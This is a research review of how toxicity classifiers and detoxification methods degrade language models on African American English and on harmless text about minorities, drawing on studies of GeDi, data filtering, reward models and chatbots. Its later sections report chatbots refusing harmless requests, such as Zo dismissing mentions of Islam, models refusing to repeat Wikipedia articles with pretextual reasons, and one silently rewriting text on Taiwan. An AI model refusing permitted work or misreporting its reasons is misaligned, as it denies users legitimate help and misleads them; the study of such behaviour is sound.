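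A low false positive rate is also less reassuring when a classifier is used as a reward than when it is used for moderation. If a harmless sentence scores 0.4 and the moderation threshold is 0.5, a moderator never sees it. When the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, there is no threshold, so the same sentence gets 0.35 less reward than one that scores 0.05.

Hartmann and colleagues measured such differences by replacing words for minorities with words for the majority in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average. The bias was small for women and Black people, and terms for Latinos usually scored lower than those for White people. OpenAI's service had the least bias in this test. Commercial services therefore still had the sampling bias that Dixon and colleagues described, but its size depended on the group and the service.

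Language models used as classifiers seem to have less trouble with neutral mentions of a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models, all from Chinese developers, on English sentences from HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech detection. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But only some groups' test sentences included reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for themselves. Sentences with such slurs made up 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the model's excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Most other combinations of model and group showed no clear excess.

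In the same comparison, Hy4 Preview also missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions, the gap for women didn't shrink significantly, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more hate against immigrants, so a written policy can introduce new errors. The test uses sentences built from templates, only 96 of which are harmless, so it may miss false positives that occur in ordinary posts.

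Reclaimed slurs are still hard to classify because the same word can be friendly or hostile depending on who says it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four systems built for moderation, four general language models and Perspective on posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how it handled these posts. They argue that a published policy makes mistakes easier to correct, but that definitions in the instructions can't replace judgement about context.

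There is less evidence on whether African American English (AAE) still causes false positives. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify classifiers, gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard English. This was a small project by one independent researcher, and a ratio of average scores doesn't show how many harmless texts the classifier would flag.

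Classifiers can also miss toxic text written in dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on AAE and four other dialects, including Jamaican and Indian English. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones. According to a summary of earlier research in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), general reward models often rate AAE text lower, and their accuracy on it is 4% lower on average.

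### How optimisation enlarges the error

Suppose 80% of a model's output is ordinary text, 10% is harmless text about a minority and 10% is toxic. A classifier estimates the probability that each kind is non-toxic as 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. The 0.6 is a modest error, and with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would still sort every text correctly.

We can now steer the model by multiplying each share by its non-toxic probability raised to the power ω, then rescaling. GeDi is based on this formula, which, with a suitable reward, also gives the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. All the numbers are invented.

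| Kind of text | No steering | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| Harmless, about a minority | 10% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Toxic | 10% | 1.2% | 0.13% | 0.0002% |

Steering works well up to ω = 1, where it removes 8.8 percentage points of toxic text and 2.8 points of harmless text about the minority. Raising ω from 1 to 2 removes another 1.1 points of toxic text and 2.5 points of harmless text. Raising it from 2 to 5 removes 0.13 points of toxic text and 3.5 points of harmless text, or about 27 harmless texts for every toxic one.

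This happens because the error compounds. Each increase of ω by 1 multiplies the amount of minority text, relative to ordinary text, by 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63. Toxic text shrinks much faster, by a factor of about 0.11, but soon there is hardly any left to remove, while the minority text keeps shrinking as ω increases. At GeDi's setting of ω = 30, this formula would leave one text about the minority in roughly eight million, although GeDi's token-by-token steering would have a different effect.

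Between ω = 2 and ω = 5, the average toxicity score falls from 0.068 to 0.054. About nine tenths of that drop comes from the model writing less about the minority, which can't be detected from the score alone.

Toxic text that the classifier fails to recognise can become more common under optimisation. Suppose a tenth of the toxic texts in the example contain veiled abuse and get the same 0.95 as ordinary text. Their share of the output rises from 1% to 1.2% at ω = 5, when they are as common as harmless text about the minority. This is a realistic concern, because the commercial services missed much of ToxiGen's hate speech.

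The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Scores vary within each kind of text. Some harmless texts about a minority would score 0.95 and survive, so the model would probably write about the group in a narrower way instead of falling silent.
- Real training usually stops short of the ideal result, and developers can choose a weak setting.
- The prompt limits what the model can write. If a prompt allows only text about the minority, 90% of it harmless and 10% toxic, then ω = 2 makes 99.7% of the output harmless and none of the minority text gives way to ordinary text. The loss occurs where the model is free to choose another subject or style.

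So we can't use the example to predict how much a real model loses, but the basic pattern occurs in practice. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, raising ω in GeDi made the model's predictions worse for AAE much faster than for WAE, and stronger settings of the other steering and training methods also widened the gap between the two dialects.

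## What happens to minority dialects?

Detoxification harms language models' performance more on African-American English (AAE) than on White-Aligned English (WAE). Researchers have measured this for steering methods, further training on non-toxic text and filtered training data. A literature search found no such test of reinforcement learning with a toxicity score as the reward. Reward models trained on human preferences also tend to favour standard English, but the strength of this tendency depends on the source of the researchers' AAE text.

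### The same tweets in two dialects

In the main experiment, from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, excluding comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic.

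The test used a 2020 collection of 2,019 AAE tweets, each with a WAE version written by crowdworkers. Both versions mean the same thing, so a difference in results can't come from the subject of the tweets.

Xu and colleagues first measured perplexity on the tweets that Perspective scored as harmless. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. PPLM, GeDi and further training raised it on both dialects, but disproportionately on AAE. (They left the output filter out of this test because it doesn't change the model's token probabilities.) Raising ω in GeDi increased the ratio of AAE to WAE perplexity from 3 to almost 400. The gap in loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, grew from 1.1 to 6.0 nats.

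They then took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models continue each one for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers per example compared a detoxified model's continuation with one by the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. Raters also found the text from every method except further training less fluent than GPT-2's.

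Quality fell further after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts on every measure, with the largest gap in staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's text on that measure only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. Given a prompt about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect, but all the detoxified models tended to change the subject after AAE prompts.

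### Dialect bias or unfamiliar text?

Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which AAE is more likely to be labeled toxic. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. They trained the methods on comments from news sites but tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the rise in perplexity on WAE. It may also explain part of the extra rise on AAE, since AAE tweets presumably look even less like news comments than WAE tweets do. If so, further training on comments would make a model worse at AAE even if every label were correct. They don't report results for a second model trained on a random sample of comments, toxic ones included, which would be a useful control. The cause matters for any remedy, because better labels can't make up for a lack of AAE in the data.

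The ratio of 400 also exaggerates what a user would notice, so the human test is a better guide to the practical damage. A model will practically never write a word with a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion, but the second probability adds 13.8 nats more to the loss. At GeDi's default ω of 30, perplexity became almost infinite, so Xu and colleagues set ω to 0.3 when they compared the methods.

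Their choice of tweets may have hidden some of the damage. If Perspective wrongly scored a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, the tweet ended up in the toxic set, where higher perplexity counts as success. On the other hand, some of the AAE prompts, including the one about the disrespectful man, contain a reclaimed slur where the WAE version has "guy", so part of the apparent reaction to the dialect may be a reaction to that word.

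*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), which introduced UDDIA, used the same pairs of tweets and 25 continuations per prompt. All the methods it compared produced less fluent text after AAE prompts. But one version of UDDIA produced more fluent text than the original model, especially after AAE prompts, which suggests that detoxification doesn't have to reduce fluency. The paper measured fluency by perplexity, though, which can also improve because a model has switched to standard English.

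### Models trained on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they trained from scratch on filtered web text. They sampled 10,000 tweets whose wording indicated AAE or WAE with a probability above 0.8. The two sets can also differ in subject, because the tweets aren't translations of each other.

The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 per token on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times (e^0.76) as high on AAE as on WAE. A likely reason is that AAE makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, the training collection. Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on AAE.

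Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts. The table compares the unfiltered model with the one trained on documents that scored at most 0.05. The human ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, unfiltered | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, filtered | 0.39 | 0.34 |
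| Toxicity probability, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, unfiltered | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Average human rating, filtered | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Filtering reduced the toxicity probability, as measured with Perspective, by 69% after AAE prompts and by 76% after WAE prompts. The ratio of AAE to WAE toxicity probability therefore rose from 1.2 to 1.6, although the absolute difference shrank. Human raters found about as much toxicity after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts, both before and after filtering, so Perspective may have mistaken harmless AAE-like continuations for toxic ones.

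The human ratings can't settle this. They come from 100 texts per setting, and the standard error of the difference between the dialects is about 0.05, larger than the average toxicity of the filtered model's text. They also measure the average toxicity of the continuations, while the automatic scores measure the most toxic of 25, and two models with the same average can still differ in how often they write something very toxic.

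### How a filter can hide the loss of a dialect

Loss and perplexity can also understate the damage, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, and the software keeps generating until it accepts one. The filtered system then writes text y with probability

P(y) × a(y) / Z,

where P(y) is the model's original probability, a(y) is the chance that the filter accepts y, and Z is the overall acceptance rate. Z can't exceed 1 and a(y) is at least ε, so no text becomes less probable than ε × P(y). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token rises by at most −(1/n) × ln ε.

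For example, a filter might accept every WAE text but only 1% of AAE texts. The system would then write AAE 100 times less often relative to WAE, but the loss on a 50-token AAE text would rise by at most ln(100) / 50 ≈ 0.09 nats per token, and perplexity by about 10%. So although a large loss gap is good evidence that a model has lost coverage of a dialect, a model with a small gap may have lost coverage too.

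### Should a model use reclaimed slurs?

If a detoxified model stops writing some AAE words, that isn't necessarily a fault. Welbl and colleagues didn't tell their raters a prompt's dialect or its author's race, and acknowledge that some may not have known about reclaimed slurs. But they argue that this matters less for a model's text than for a person's, because a language model doesn't belong to any group. They therefore consider it unsafe for a model to use reclaimed slurs, though they accept there are exceptions.

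This is a reasonable rule for a chatbot speaking in its own voice, and some AAE speakers may want it to go further. *Rejected Dialects*, a study of reward models covered below, summarizes a 2025 study by Finch and others in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The rule is much less convincing when a model continues or edits someone else's text. If a Black user asks for help with a message to a friend, the user is the speaker, so the model's lack of identity is irrelevant. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when writing tools corrected their dialect, and other research in which they wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. Novelists have a similar claim to choose the dialect of their dialogue.

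The argument also applies to only a handful of words, so it is no reason to expect a model to lose AAE's grammar, such as the habitual "be" or double negatives like "ain't nobody". A model can also avoid writing a word and still understand it. Xu and colleagues worry particularly about understanding, because if a model understands AAE poorly, AAE speakers might have to switch to WAE to get good results, and some might stop using the system.

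### The missing test of reinforcement learning

Xu et al. and Welbl et al. tested steering, filtering and ordinary training, but not reinforcement learning. Faal et al., who trained GPT-2 with PPO against a toxicity classifier, cite both studies as a reason to build a less biased reward. But their own bias tests use prompts about gender, race and religion, and don't measure whether the model can still write AAE.

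In theory, the same problem should occur. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a prompt in AAE or WAE, and the classifier gives the harmless AAE version a toxicity score of 0.25 and the WAE version 0.05. The reward is 1 minus toxicity, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. The ideal model then divides the odds of the AAE version by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and writes it 12% of the time.

Real training could do less damage than this because it usually stops short of the ideal. It could also do more, because a model can carry over what it learns to other prompts. The KL penalty gives only limited protection because it applies to the prompts used in training, and web sentences like those in RealToxicityPrompts probably contain little AAE. A model could stay close to the original on the training prompts and still change a lot on AAE prompts. Quark's reversed penalty should protect a dialect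 better, since it heavily penalizes ruling out tokens that were likely under the original model, but this prediction has not been tested.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) looked for bias against African American English (AAE) in 17 reward models of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It used prompts from a standard benchmark, RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Two rule-based programs translated these texts into AAE, one by changing the grammar and the other by changing spellings to reflect pronunciation.

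The reward models picked the preferred answer less often in African American English (AAE). Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores themselves. The table gives the range of effect sizes across the 17 models. The effect size is the average difference in score, in standard deviations, and is positive when the model scored standard English higher.

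| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark texts and their machine translations into AAE | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written texts in both dialects | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Answers in both dialects to an AAE prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Answers in both dialects to a standard English prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 |

The third row is the most relevant to training. All 17 models gave higher scores to standard English answers even when the prompt was in AAE, so a language model trained on their scores would be rewarded for answering AAE speakers in standard English.

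On the human-written texts, however, nine of the reward models significantly preferred the AAE version, six preferred standard English and two had no significant preference. Mire and colleagues put more weight on the benchmark because these texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models are not built to score. But the machine translations can look like badly spelled text. One of them contains "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that gives misspelled text lower scores would seem biased against AAE in this test, so the bias could be real but smaller than it appears in the first row.

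Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems in AAE and standard English, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores to the two dialects. On average, they scored standard English higher on algorithm problems and AAE higher on logic and planning. The effect sizes never exceeded 0.25.

That result is less relevant to training than it may seem, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. During reinforcement learning, the language model can't choose the user's dialect. If a reward model takes 0.4 points off every answer to an AAE question, the ranking of those answers doesn't change, and the ideal language model stays the same. What the language model learns would change if the reward model scored AAE answers lower than standard English answers to the same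 question, but Yang's test doesn't measure that.

### Does preference training change the bias?

Researchers have studied the effects of preference training on dialects less than they have studied the reward models. According to Mire and colleagues, Ryan and others found in 2024 that this training affects several global varieties of English unequally. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, come closest to a before-and-after test for AAE. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers using three methods. DPO and ORPO learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, while RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. That reward model was one of the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested, and it preferred standard English in both the machine-translated and the human-written texts.

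Barnhart and colleagues measured the model's attitude to AAE speakers. They gave it a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is", with the quotation in AAE or standard English, and compared the probabilities of adjectives that could follow. For each trait t, the association score is the average over n pairs of

log [P(t | AAE quotation) / P(t | standard English quotation)].

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English (AAE) than with standard English. The original Llama associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three training methods changed this pattern much. On a separate set of tweets that weren't matched for meaning, almost every model associated AAE with less prestigious jobs.

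This is weak evidence that preference training leaves existing stereotypes about AAE speakers mostly intact. Barnhart and colleagues tested what the model associates with the dialect, not how well the model writes in it, so their results don't show whether training preserves the model's command of AAE. They also used preference rewards rather than toxicity scores, and ran RLOO for only one pass through the data.

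### Dialect tests of recent models

Recent models still handle AAE worse than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 AAE tweets and their standard English translations, which a Gemini model produced. Each text was split into a beginning and a continuation. The standard English continuation was more predictable to all six models, even after a beginning in AAE.

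The models also had to choose the better continuation explicitly. When a text began in AAE, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 was an exception on one set of pairs, picking AAE 63.4% of the time, but it did so only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs from the same collection. These percentages therefore probably depend a lot on the choice of examples.

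The researchers also compared types of AAE grammar. Every model preferred standard English most strongly when the AAE text had double negatives such as "ain't nobody", which suggests that the preference isn't due only to slurs and swearing. Part of it may come from the translations, though. A language model wrote all the standard English versions, and its polished sentences may be easier for other language models to predict than any human tweet.

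Yang avoided that issue by using reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten themselves. Nine base models without preference training had a loss 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token higher on the AAE versions than on the standard English ones. The average gap of 0.56 nats makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. This ratio can't be compared directly with GPT-2's ratio of 3 on tweets, because tweets differ more from ordinary web text than reasoning problems do.

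Newer models from every family Yang tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also solved fewer of the problems when they were written in AAE. In a test of smaller open models, switching to AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. A general weakness with unusual spelling therefore doesn't fully explain the difficulty with AAE.

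Neither of these 2026 studies shows that detoxification caused the gap. The base models in Yang's test already had it, as did GPT-2 before Xu and colleagues detoxified the model, and a shortage of AAE in the training text may be enough to explain it. To find out how much a safety reward adds to the gap, researchers would need to test the same model on AAE before and after training with that reward.

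## What happens to identity terms and sensitive topics?

Detoxification makes language models worse at predicting harmless text about minorities, much as it does with text in African-American English (AAE). Detoxified models may also write about these groups less often, but this is less certain because the main studies measured prediction error and didn't count how often the models mentioned them. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests about religion, sexuality or history, but much of this probably comes from refusal training and separate filters rather than from toxicity scores.

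### Harmless text about minorities

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues tested their detoxified GPT-2 models on tweets that mention minorities as well as on the two dialects. They collected tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", removed those that Perspective scored as toxic and randomly sampled 1,000 of the rest. PPLM, the gradient method, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. Loss per token therefore rose by 0.74 nats on the first group and 1.46 nats on the second, about twice as much. GeDi and further training on non-toxic text also raised perplexity disproportionately on tweets with identity terms, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

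This comparison is weaker than the one between dialects, where each AAE tweet had a WAE version with the same meaning. The tweets with identity terms were probably more often about politics or religion than the WAE tweets were. Tweets with words such as "straight" or "Christian" would have been a better control. Xu and colleagues used only the dialect tweets as prompts in their human evaluation, so we don't know how much worse the models' writing about minorities became.

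To test models trained on filtered web text, Welbl and colleagues used BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences sorted by subject, instead of keywords. They compared sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted text about men and women almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women.

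The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than sentences about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68), yet filtering raised the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. So detoxification can create a bias rather than enlarge an existing one. The cause is unclear. Wikipedia biographies rarely contain insults, so the filter presumably removed other web pages with similar names and words.

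The filter raises loss much more on texts with high Perspective scores. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 nats per token on web documents that scored below 0.1, but by 0.90 on those that scored 0.5 or more. If Perspective wrongly gives a harmless document about a minority a score of 0.5 or more, loss on that document is likely to rise by much of the amount intended for abusive text.

### What the figure for "gay" means

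Welbl and colleagues also looked at the outputs that still scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of these for the unfiltered model, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs, and in 30.2% for the model with the strictest training filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the two models.

These figures don't show that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often, because they cover only high-scoring texts. If 500 of 10,000 texts from the unfiltered model scored above 0.5, but only 50 of 10,000 from the filtered model did, about 20 high-scoring texts would contain "gay" before filtering and 15 after it, even though their share would have risen sevenfold. To tell whether the filtered model avoids the subject, we would need the share of all its outputs that contain the word, but Welbl and colleagues give that share only for the unfiltered model.

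One of the researchers read 50 of these high-scoring continuations, chosen at random, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This is one reader's rough check, but it suggests that training a model to avoid such text would remove harmless writing as well as abuse.

### How loss hides a missing subject

An output filter can almost stop a model from writing about a subject while barely raising its loss on texts about that subject (see the section on dialects). On a 100-token text about Islam, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 nats per token if the filter let through one such text in 100, and by at most 0.18 if it let through one in 100 million. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the average loss on ordinary web text by 0.29.

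This is because loss is an average over tokens, whereas a filter accepts or rejects a whole text. The test also gives the model the beginning of each text. After "The imam opened the mosque", the model can predict the next words fairly well, even if it would never start such a sentence itself.

Welbl and colleagues estimated this for a filter that keeps the least toxic of four samples. The loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 nats per token for each of the six groups in their test, which looks like slight and evenly spread damage. But their formula allows for a strong effect on particular texts. If F is the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given text, and no two texts tie, choosing the best of K samples multiplies that text's probability by

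K × (1 − F)^(K−1).

A harmless text that the classifier scores as more toxic than 90% of the output has its probability multiplied by 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004, which makes it 250 times rarer. If the text is 100 tokens long, its loss rises by only 0.055 nats per token.

Welbl and colleagues show that a model trained on filtered data, like one with an output filter, can have a small loss gap and a strong bias. They argue that if a model had learned its training data perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on what remains would have the same effect as filtering the training data.

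### Counting what a model writes

A direct test would measure how often and how well a model writes about a subject. To measure how often, researchers could give the original and detoxified models the same prompts, which should leave the subject open, and count only the harmless texts about a group, since detoxification is meant to remove abusive ones. A keyword search could find candidates, but people should decide which are harmless, because the toxicity classifier would repeat its mistakes.

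The test needs a large sample. If 0.7% of the original model's texts are harmless texts about gay people and detoxification halves that share, a sample of 10,000 texts from each model would contain about 70 such texts from the original model and 35 from the detoxified one. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. With 1,000 texts from each, the counts would be about 7 for the original model and 3 or 4 for the detoxified one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

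Measuring the quality of text about a group requires prompts that make the subject unavoidable, such as a request for a story about a Muslim family. Raters who don't know which model wrote which text could then compare relevance, accuracy and fluency. The raters should include members of the group, who are more likely to notice when a story is wrong or leaves out something important. For example, a model might mention Muslims as often as it did before training, but only in connection with holidays, because stories about discrimination get higher toxicity scores.

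### Microsoft's Zo

Long before these studies, some chatbots avoided whole subjects. Microsoft released Zo in late 2016, nine months after it shut down Tay, a chatbot that users had manipulated into making racist remarks. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo refused from the start to discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

A writer for Quartz tested Microsoft's chatbot Zo for more than a year and described the results in 2018 in *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Zo replied sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but when the writer added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but replied normally to "We have church on Sunday". If the user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

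Blocking sensitive topics didn't reliably prevent offensive remarks. *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* (Entrepreneur) describes how BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", even though Microsoft had tried to make the chatbot ignore religion. Microsoft said it had corrected the error.

Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo as a detoxified model that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Zo illustrates the harm they worry about well, since a user who mentions being bullied for their religion gets a worse answer than one who leaves the religion out. But it is weak evidence about toxicity classifiers, because Zo reacted the same way to certain terms whatever the context, which suggests a list of blocked terms. One of them was "bar mitzvah", which is uncommon in insults. Microsoft told Quartz that it used machine learning and rules, among other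 things, but declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" led to a negative response.

### Do chatbots refuse harmless questions?

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, made it easier to measure excessive caution. It pairs harmless prompts that look dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous. In response to a harmless prompt about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

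XSTest is mainly useful for finding models that react to alarming words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also tested downloadable models on harmless statements about social groups from ToxiGen and Wikipedia material from BOLD. Two language models classified the answers and agreed closely on which ones were refusals. The table shows, for some of the tested models, the share of harmless prompts each refused.

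| Model | ToxiGen | BOLD | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

The XSTest figures are probably too low. XSTest has 450 prompts, only 250 of them harmless, and all the figures are multiples of 1/450. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450, Llama 3 8B refused 19 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 7.6%.

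Refusals on ToxiGen also varied by group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. When a prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. But many of these prompts are statements without a question, so the refusal rate for real questions may be lower.

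This caution didn't reliably make the models safer. Across all the models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers was close to zero. In another benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the dangerous ones. It was also especially likely to produce harmful text about people with mental disabilities.

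Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within a family of models. Their figures for Llama don't fit that conclusion well, since refusals on BOLD fell from 8.9% to 0.5% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other evidence points to fewer refusals over time. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models a total of 512 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as elections and human rights. The models refused less often than those in a similar test in 2024. Most were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case.

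The user's identity can also matter. *Dialect vs Demographics* found 706 sentence openings from BOLD that models completed in some conditions but not in others. For example, a model might complete an opening when the user was described as White or when no race was given, but evade the task when the user stated a marginalised identity. The number alone doesn't show how often models followed this pattern, because random variation can also produce mixed results. The automatic refusal test searched for phrases such as "please provide", so it could also count a request for clarification as an evasion.

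### Sensitive topics and changing policies

Refusals can change from one week to the next. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measured them every two weeks by asking models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, including religion, abortion and police violence. On average, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, DeepSeek's chatbot 2.5% in English, and GPT-5 1.2%.

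In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%. It began refusing two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing details of procedures and dosages. A Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news at the time, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection.

GPT-4.1 also began to refuse more articles about abortion, so some requests were repeated 100 times. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular tests. A single run can therefore miss a refusal that happens most of the time.

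The models' stated reasons for refusing aren't always convincing. When GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, it said the text was too long, but it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. GPT-5 refused to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and offered a neutral summary instead. It also refused to repeat an article on the Weinstein effect, a wave of sexual abuse allegations, because the allegations could be defamatory.

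A model that refuses to copy an article may still discuss its subject, so these rates are weak evidence of how often users' questions go unanswered. A neutral summary may also be more useful than a copy. However, Dai and colleagues didn't count responses that silently changed the text. DeepSeek, for example, replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". The newest OpenAI model they tested dates from August 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

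### Filters outside the model

Some of what looks like a model's refusal comes from a separate moderation filter. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five such filters, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Their measure of suppression for a group i is

false positive rate for text about group i / false positive rate for all text.

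If a filter flags 8% of harmless texts about disabled people and 5% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.6. The filters were more likely than average to flag harmless text about seven of the nine groups tested, with small differences between filters. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and White people, so mentioning identity can raise the risk of being flagged even when the group isn't a minority.

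The filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. They made fewer mistakes on AI-generated texts than on short user comments. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services also tend to flag counter-speech, which argues against hatred, so a filter can block useful writing on the subject.

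A violence filter has similar problems with history and news. In Dai and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia articles, and 81.5% of the flagged content was flagged for violence. This included biographical material about the car accident in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died.

### Toxicity score or refusal training?

The models that Xu and Welbl tested had no refusal training, so it can't have caused their losses on text about minorities. The causes are harder to separate in chatbots because developers combine several kinds of training and filtering. Some chatbot behavior clearly has little to do with toxicity. A score for offensive language gives a model no reason to withhold medical dosages or to state that Taiwan belongs to China, and a score based only on the output wouldn't depend on the user's stated race.

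*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on 29 sensitive survey questions. The models refused questions about LGBTQ+ people most often, 42% of the time, but were reasonably accurate when they did answer, which suggests that they refused questions they could have answered. Several models trained only to predict text or imitate example answers also often failed to answer sensitive questions, but without the same gap between these and other questions. The extra refusals on sensitive subjects therefore probably came from later safety training.

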